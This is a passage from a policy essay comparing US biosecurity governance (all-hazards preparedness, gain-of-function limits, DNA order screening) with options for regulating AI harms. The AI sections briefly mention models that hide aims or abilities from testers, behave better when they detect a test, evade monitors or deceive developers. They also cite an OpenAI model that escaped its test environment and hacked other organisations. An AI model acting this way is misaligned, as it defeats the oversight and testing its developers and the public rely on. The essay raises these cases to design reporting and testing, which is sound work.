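| Programmes that also serve other aims, such as public health and basic science | $5.86 billion | about 88% |
| Programmes solely for biodefence | $853 million | about 12% |

By this count, most of the money had more than one use, but the count relies on stated aims, which are weak evidence of what a programme achieves. A grant can list public health among its purposes and still fund research on a microbe that almost never infects anyone. In 2005 hundreds of microbiologists complained in an open letter that the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of American medical research, was favouring research on such microbes over research on common diseases.

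Spending on deliberate attacks and natural outbreaks also differed in timing. Biodefence spending rose after the anthrax letters and stayed high for more than a decade, although no comparable attack followed. KFF's *The U.S. Government and Global Health Security* reports that American funding to help other countries detect and contain outbreaks was usually $400 million to $500 million a year before COVID-19, but jumped to $1.34 billion in 2015, after Ebola had already spread through West Africa. Fear of another attack could sustain biodefence spending in quiet years, whereas this funding for natural outbreaks mostly rose during epidemics and then fell back.

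### The all-hazards law and COVID-19

Bird flu and Hurricane Katrina gave Congress reasons to look beyond terrorism. In December 2006 it passed the Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act, without a recorded vote in either chamber. "All-hazards" planning means preparing for attacks, accidents, natural disease and other disasters together. The law put one senior health official in charge of emergencies and created the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA) to help companies develop vaccines and drugs. BARDA could work on pandemic influenza and new diseases as well as on defenses against weapons, and BioShield continued alongside it.

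COVID-19 tested both kinds of preparation. The *New York Times* reported in 2021 that, for most of the previous decade, nearly half of the yearly budget of the Strategic National Stockpile, the government's emergency store of medical supplies, had gone to anthrax vaccine, which was useless against a coronavirus. The government had also handed out tens of millions of the stockpile's respirator masks, which help against almost any disease that spreads through the air, during the 2009 influenza pandemic and never fully replaced them. In March 2020 the stockpile held about 1% of the masks officials thought a severe pandemic would require.

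Vaccines did better because developers could adapt a general method. An mRNA vaccine gives cells genetic instructions for making a harmless piece of a virus, so a developer can adapt it to a new virus by changing the instructions. US defence and health agencies had supported research on these vaccines before COVID-19 emerged. Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and the US drug regulator authorised two mRNA vaccines that December.

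The regulator used emergency use authorisation, which lets it permit a product before full approval. Congress had created that power in the BioShield law of 2004. *Biodefense and emergency use authorization* describes how the new homeland security establishment had taken up biodefence by then. The procedure was written for bioterrorism, but it worked equally well in a natural pandemic because it did not depend on where the disease came from.

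Money spent on one threat sometimes helps with another. BioShield had supported a smallpox vaccine, and in 2022 doctors used it against mpox, a related virus that was spreading naturally. That was partly luck, since one vaccine happens to work on both viruses.

General capacity did not guarantee success either, because it did not ensure that officials would use it quickly or that the public would trust them. An international index ranked the United States as the best-prepared country in 2019, but its first COVID-19 test kits were faulty and more than a million Americans died. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) treats the pandemic as a stress test that exposed failures in the country's systems for monitoring disease.

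Broad aims have also outgrown the budget. ASPR's *Public Health Emergency Medical Countermeasures Enterprise Multiyear Budget* (2026), from the federal office for health emergencies, says that planning now covers accidents and a wider range of natural diseases, while the older threats remain. According to CIDRAP's *Federal health agencies say they need a big funding bump*, agencies are asking for $53.5 billion for 2027 to 2029 but would get $20 billion if funding stayed the same. With so large a gap, they will have to choose between threats even if one label covers them all.

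### New limits on risky research

COVID-19 also intensified the argument about laboratories. Some people suspect the virus came from one, while others think the evidence points to animals. In May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to suspend federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which makes a microbe more harmful by giving it new abilities.

The U.S. Government's permanent rules, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, bar federal funding for work that meets two conditions. The work must seek, achieve or carry a substantial risk of at least one of seven outcomes, such as making a microbe spread more easily, resist treatment or infect new species. It must also be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences". A new independent body reviews projects that might meet this definition and, where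 practicable, makes a recommendation within 90 days. Scientists who fail to recognise and report such work can lose federal funding for up to five years.

Cobb (2026) explains in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* that earlier rules applied to a limited list of microbes, while the new ones apply to any microbe and depend on the possible consequences. A list misses dangers that nobody has thought of. A test based on consequences can cover those, but it also catches ordinary work because scientists must guess how reviewers will judge it. For example, growing tuberculosis bacteria alongside a drug to learn how they become resistant fits one of the seven outcomes, although tuberculosis spreads slowly and doctors can treat it.

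Such cases have already arisen. 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese account of the dispute, reports that 40 projects paused in 2025 remain on hold, about half of them on tuberculosis. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, a longtime supporter of stricter oversight, said the policy could be too loose or too strict. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins University, thought its purpose was to discourage all research on infectious disease. The American Society for Microbiology said it would hamper the response to future outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

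The policy exempts the development of essential medical products. Still, a rule suited to preventing accidents can weaken the defence against natural disease. Earlier oversight had a milder form of this problem, because funders could approve a risky experiment if they thought the benefits justified it. The new policy does not allow this for research that meets its definition.

The document also combines laboratory safety with international rivalry. It bans federal funding for any life sciences research in a "country of concern", even if the microbe is harmless. The two bans are in separate categories, so officials could relax one without changing the other. The policy covers only federal money, and the government says it needs a new law to stop privately funded work. Agencies have until mid-January 2027 to issue detailed guidance, and the 2025 suspension continues until they issue it and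 the review system is in place.

### Checking who buys DNA

A person who wants to build a virus doesn't need to steal one if a company will make its genetic material to order. In 2002 scientists showed that this was possible by making poliovirus from scratch. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes the rules that followed as a series of reactions by companies and the government, beginning with voluntary checks. According to *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*, the select agent rules apply to complete genetic material that can produce a listed virus, but not to shorter dangerous sequences.

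The White House replaced the 2024 screening rules on 5 November 2026, 15 months after its own deadline. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* sets out the requirements. Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA from approved suppliers. Those suppliers must verify their customers and check every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units of DNA, for sequences linked to dangerous microbes or toxins. Machines that print DNA inside a laboratory must refuse jobs that a verified screening system has not authorised. The rules take full effect in October 2027.

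Screening fits deliberate misuse well because it applies to a supplier, who can refuse an order before any harm occurs. AI laws on biological weapons try to limit the help a model gives, while screening limits access to the materials a person would still need. Guha and colleagues had recommended attention to this step in their work on AI regulation.

The policy's main weakness is its coverage, since a buyer with private money can use a supplier that does no checks. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting in *Science*, describes other gaps. The biologist Kevin Esvelt pointed out that a buyer could split an order into short pieces and buy them from several companies, and Gronvall noted that the policy does not cover DNA printers already in use. NIST is responsible for testing the screening systems but has no guarantee of enough money to do it.

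Two bipartisan bills could extend screening to the whole American market, and NTI, a nonprofit that works to reduce nuclear and biological threats, wants Congress to merge them. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, attributes the political momentum partly to shared worries about national security and partly to the industry itself. Companies that pay for screening have a reason to want a law because they now compete with companies that skip it. Neither bill has passed, despite their narrow scope and unusually friendly industry support.

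### When one response serves several causes

The table compares the main measures by the kind of outbreak they help with.

| Measure | Deliberate attack | Laboratory accident | Natural outbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease surveillance | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Vaccine methods that developers can adapt | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Spare hospital capacity | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Anthrax vaccine stockpile | Only if the weapon is anthrax | Only if the microbe is anthrax | Hardly, since natural human cases are rare |
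| Select agent rules | Make theft harder | Help a little, through registration and inspection | No, and may slow research |
| Screening of DNA orders | Makes a dangerous sequence harder to get | Hardly | No |
| Limits on gain-of-function research | Help a little | Yes | No, and may slow research |

The measures that help in all three cases take effect once people are exposed or ill, when the origin of the disease matters much less. Preventing an outbreak means acting on its cause, and a thief, a careless technician and an infected bat require different measures. Bundling therefore suited biosecurity much better for response than for prevention. This also explains how a single all-hazards programme could satisfy Tinbergen's rule.

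The shared measures had practical advantages too. A surveillance network that looks for plague also finds food poisoning, so its staff stay in practice and local officials have a reason to keep it running. Koblentz contrasted this with sensors for smuggled nuclear material, which have no other use. Spending on hospital capacity and vaccine research gives institutions money instead of restricting them, so few people had cause to oppose it in Congress. The rules on laboratories and DNA orders, which burden particular scientists and companies, stayed in separate laws and policies, where disputes about them could not easily block money for hospitals.

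A shared institution did not help when officials used it for a purpose its staff did not share. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US government asked public health agencies to vaccinate 500,000 health workers against smallpox, a disease that had not infected anyone since 1978. The government made this request because of the war, not because of a medical assessment of the vaccine's risks and benefits. Fewer than 40,000 workers were vaccinated before the government suspended the programme.

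## When does it help to handle AI harms together?

All-hazards planning worked for disease because patients need much the same care whatever made them ill. People who want governments to handle AI harms together think these harms also have much in common. They point to shared research, harms that worsen one another, allies who can support the same policy for different reasons, and policy instruments that address several harms.

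### Research that belongs together

Nelson defended the broad meaning of "AI safety" partly on historical grounds. In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) instead look for the most useful definition, and conclude that a research project belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. This covers misinformation and bias as well as misaligned superintelligence, but leaves out work with other aims, such as deciding who may legitimately hold power.

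They compare their definition with two narrower ones. One limits the field to catastrophes from future systems, and the other to the methods of safety engineering. They argue that a good definition should explain what existing research has in common and help reduce harm. The catastrophe definition explains this research poorly, because most technical work studies present models and applies to many harms. A language model can produce hate speech and bomb instructions because its training text contained both. The two narrow definitions also give some projects lower priority before anyone asks how much harm those projects would prevent.

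One worry is that catastrophe research would lose out in a broad field. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that it would lose only its automatic priority and keep whatever priority it earned on merit. This assumes that funders can compare merits across harms. Nobody can estimate the chance of a misaligned superintelligence well enough to rank a project on it against one on election deepfakes, and a funder might favour the project with more measurable results. Reserving some money for catastrophe research is therefore defensible even in a broad field.

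Some evidence suggests that the field is divided between AI safety and AI ethics. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, sorted 6,442 papers from 12 conferences by which camp's vocabulary they used. About 83% of collaborations stayed within one camp, and 5% of the papers supplied more than 85% of the links between the camps. But about half of the researchers with two or more of these papers had used both vocabularies, so the division is less complete than the 83% figure suggests. Specialists in most fields also work mainly with each other.

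A definition that works well for research can still be a bad one for law. If a research field is too broad, researchers lose some time on irrelevant talks. A law's definition determines whom the government can fine or shut down, and the maker of an image generator would not know what a duty to "prevent harm from AI" required. Harding and Kirk-Giannini want researchers to share conferences, companies to stop separating "ethics" teams from "safety" teams, and officials to consult experts on every kind of harm. A legislative committee can consult all those experts and still write a narrow bill.

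In *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, Kasirzadeh (2025) opposes equating AI safety with extinction risk, partly because a wider view of the field lets laws "target specific, observable failure modes". The paper describes a review of 383 peer-reviewed papers on AI safety, very few of which dealt explicitly with extinction.

### Small harms that add up

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) argues that the usual division between social harms and existential risk is mistaken. It distinguishes "decisive" catastrophes, which have one overwhelming cause, such as a misaligned superintelligence, from "accumulative" ones, in which smaller harms weaken society until a shock brings it down.

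The paper illustrates this with a story set in 2040. Deepfakes have made public debate nearly impossible, automation has eliminated almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and governments watch their citizens constantly. An AI-driven cyberattack then blacks out power grids on three continents. Markets crash, people who no longer trust any source of information resist efforts to restore order, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

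Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of such a blackout is 10%. If it happens, there is a 50% chance that distrust wrecks the recovery, and if that happens too, a 20% chance that war makes the collapse permanent. The chance of the whole sequence is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.2, or 1%. Halving either the chance of a blackout or the chance that distrust wrecks the recovery cuts this to 0.5%. If harms combine in this way, someone who cares only about extinction therefore has a reason to support work against misinformation.

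But the calculation does not require one remedy for all three steps. An election authority, a power regulator and a defence ministry could each halve one of the chances without consulting the others, and the total would fall to 0.125%. For example, smoking and asbestos together cause far more lung cancer than either would alone, yet governments tax cigarettes and ban asbestos. Adding up small harms shows that each matters more than it seems, but it doesn't show that one measure would reduce them all.

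Kasirzadeh also recommends central control for decisive risks, similar to the rules against the spread of nuclear weapons. For accumulative risks, Kasirzadeh recommends many bodies that each watch one sector and share what they find, much as financial regulators look for dangers to the whole banking system. The causal link is therefore a reason to share information.

The 2040 story shows how a collapse could happen but not that it is likely, and Kasirzadeh gives no probability. One objection is that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that today's societies are much more interconnected. Interconnection is a good reason to expect a collapse to spread further, but a weaker reason to expect that nobody would ever recover.

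### Agreeing on a policy for different reasons

In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) borrow the term "incompletely theorized agreement" from constitutional law. People reach such an agreement when they agree on what to do and set aside their disagreement about why. Stix and Maas recommend this when the disagreement seems impossible to settle soon and the practical problem is urgent. They cite the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as one precedent.

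They suggest four areas where people worried about present harms could cooperate with people worried about advanced AI: norms for publishing research that others could misuse, military AI, disinformation, and tools that let authorities shape what people see and believe. Both groups could support the same limits on these tools, since one may fear manipulation by companies today and the other may fear that a future government could use them to make its own values permanent.

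The members of such an agreement share a concrete policy, whereas people drawn together by a coalition magnet may share only a vague name. Stix and Maas warn that a careless agreement settles on broad principles, such as "responsible AI development", instead of a certification scheme with particular tests. The Bletchley Declaration is an example, since it committed none of its signatories to a particular rule.

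Each of the four areas could have its own law, so the argument supports a broad coalition behind a narrow bill at least as well as a broad bill. For example, a civil rights group and a group worried about extinction could both testify for a bill that dealt only with military AI.

These alliances can also break. Suppose a union and a group worried about superintelligence both back a one-year halt to new data centres. When the year ends, the union may accept retraining money while the other group still wants frontier models to be licensed. Stix and Maas call such agreements a stopgap and add that reaching one quickly can cut short a debate that would have led both sides to a better policy.

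### Different tools for accidents and attacks

Some researchers think even the technical work should be divided. In *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025) use "safety" for unintended harm and "security" for deliberate attacks, because the two require different tools.

Suppose someone sends the numbers 7, 3 and 5, followed by their sum, 15, as a check. If noise on the line turns the 3 into a 4, the receiver adds up the numbers, gets 16 and notices the error. But a forger who changes the 3 to a 4 will also change the 15 to 16, so the receiver won't notice. Stopping the forger requires cryptography, where the sender calculates the check with a secret key that the forger lacks.

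Accidents and deliberate attacks both occur within each of the three AI harms. Testing whether a chatbot gives the correct polling day can catch a mistake, but it won't stop a campaign that spreads the wrong day on purpose. A drone may recognise trucks reliably on a test range and then attack a decoy that the enemy built to fool it. A misaligned superintelligence would be an accident for its developer, yet it might hide its aims from testers as an attacker would. When an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and hacked other organisations, it was a safety failure for OpenAI and a security breach for those organisations.

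The distinction therefore rules out a single technical fix, but it is not a reason to put misinformation and superintelligence under separate headings. Lin and colleagues also want the two disciplines to share risk standards, audits and incident response, partly because an attacker can disable a safety measure such as an emergency shutdown.

### What the harms can share

Four policy instruments look most suitable for sharing. The table shows what each could do.

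| Instrument | Misinformation | Autonomous weapons | Misaligned superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Reveals new methods of deception, but there are too many fakes to report each one | Helps armed forces learn; secrecy limits what others see | Fits well if smaller failures come first |
| Whistleblower protection | Covers staff at platforms and AI companies, but not the associates of an anonymous forger | Helps if staff can take secrets to officials cleared to hear them | Fits well, since a lab's staff may be the first to see the danger |
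| Outside testing | Can measure how persuasive a model is and whether labels survive editing | Can measure errors before purchase, if the testers have clearance | Can find dangerous abilities, but has no agreed test for safe aims |
| Public expertise | Helps officials trace fakes; they also need to know election law | Helps buyers question suppliers; they also need military lawyers | Helps officials judge what a lab tells them |

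All four address superintelligence more fully than the other two harms. None would stop a determined forger or an army that wanted to use a bad weapon.

For incident reporting, Kasirzadeh recommends copying aviation's confidential database of near misses. American pilots report near misses to NASA, which cannot punish them, instead of to the aviation regulator. A frontier model's failed attempt to evade its monitors is similar to a near miss, and investigators could study each case. Misinformation would need a different rule, because a large platform might find thousands of fakes a day. Platforms should report new methods instead, which would also keep officials from having to judge individual posts, as the American cybersecurity agency did when it ran into so much trouble.

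A shared form would need to record what people did as well as what the model did. *The Conscience Fallacy* (Singhal, 2026) notes that California's rule on reporting when a model deceives its developer doesn't mention the people who prompted, deployed or configured the model. If the same model fails in a hospital and in an army, investigators need to know whether the developer or the users caused each failure.

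Outside testers could also share a format. Fearnley and Habli think the broad concept of safety is useful in "safety cases", which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The British nuclear industry developed them more than sixty years ago. When "safety" can mean many things, a developer has to say which harms it considered and why the remaining risk is acceptable. A chatbot and a drone could both have safety cases, with different evidence and limits.

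Britain's AI Security Institute has an alignment fund and has run a persuasion experiment, which shows that one group of public experts can work on dissimilar harms. Keeping both subjects was probably easier because the institute cannot fine or license anyone.

### A procedure for drafters

Cars also cause dissimilar harms. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a meeting on openness and AI safety, mentions the question of whether air pollution is a car safety issue. The United States regulates both crashes and pollution without settling that question. One federal agency sets crash standards and another limits exhaust fumes, while many states refuse to renew the registration of a car that fails an emissions test. The same registration system supports several rules, each with its own limits.

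Drafters of AI laws could do something similar in three steps:

1. **Share what measures and informs.** Put incident reports, whistleblower protection, access for testers and technical staff in a common part. Check that none of them is a hidden restriction, such as a reporting duty that only the largest companies can afford.
2. **Separate what restricts.** Give the bans, licences and penalties for each harm their own part, which defines the harm and says who must obey. Then strike out each part in turn and check that the rest still works.
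3. **Name the responsible agency for each harm.** Fearnley and Habli warn that a very broad idea of safety can blur responsibility. The agency needs legal power over the people who must obey, and the law should also say who handles a case that fits no part.

A hypothetical AI Safety Bill aims to prevent "misinformation, unlawful force and loss of control". It requires a licence for models trained with more than 10^26 operations, makes every developer publish a risk statement, and creates an AI Safety Agency to enforce both rules. The licence requirement doesn't cover the small generator that forges a candidate's voice or the small model that steers a drone. A forger will not publish a risk statement, and the agency has no authority over the armed forces. Of the three harms, only loss of control gets a policy that comes close to suiting it.

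The procedure would turn it into a bill with four parts.

| Part | Main provisions | Who must obey | Responsible agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared information | Incident and near-miss reports, whistleblower protection, access for outside testers | AI developers and large platforms; the armed forces through a secret channel | A testing institute with no power to punish |
| Election deception | A ban on knowingly misleading voters about when, where or how to vote; fast removal | Deceivers and platforms | The election authority, with prosecutors |
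| Military AI | Realistic tests before purchase; rules on human control and on target lists made by AI | The defence ministry and its suppliers | An independent inspector who reports to the legislature |
| Frontier models | Notice before training, compulsory outside tests, power to halt training or release | Developers above the compute threshold | A frontier AI regulator |

The forged recording is now illegal regardless of the size of the generator. The bill is no longer presented as a solution to all misinformation, which no single ban could be without violating free speech. The inspector handles a drone that mistakes a farmer's truck for a military one, and the frontier regulator handles a frontier model that hides an ability from testers.

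The shared institute is most useful when many customers use the same general model. Suppose army testers discover that a model behaves better when it detects a test. They tell the institute, which warns the frontier regulator and the civilian testers who had relied on the model's good results. Without the institute, each agency might have treated its own odd result as a local fault.

The drafter still has to choose between one bill and four. If each part has a majority, four bills prevent a dispute over election speech from delaying the frontier rules. If some parts can pass only through a trade, as in the invented legislature's Case A, they may have to be in the same bill. Even then, the strike-out check lets a later legislature repeal one part without damaging the others.

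A senator who dislikes the institute's reports on deception could still block funding for the whole institute, much as Rand Paul held up the law on sharing information about cyberattacks. The drafter could send those reports to the election authority instead, but the institute would then be slower to notice that one model was behind several kinds of harm.

A small country may not have enough specialists to staff three regulators and an institute. It could put its specialists in one agency and still keep separate legal powers and budgets for each harm, so that legislators could cut the powers or budget for one harm without affecting the others.
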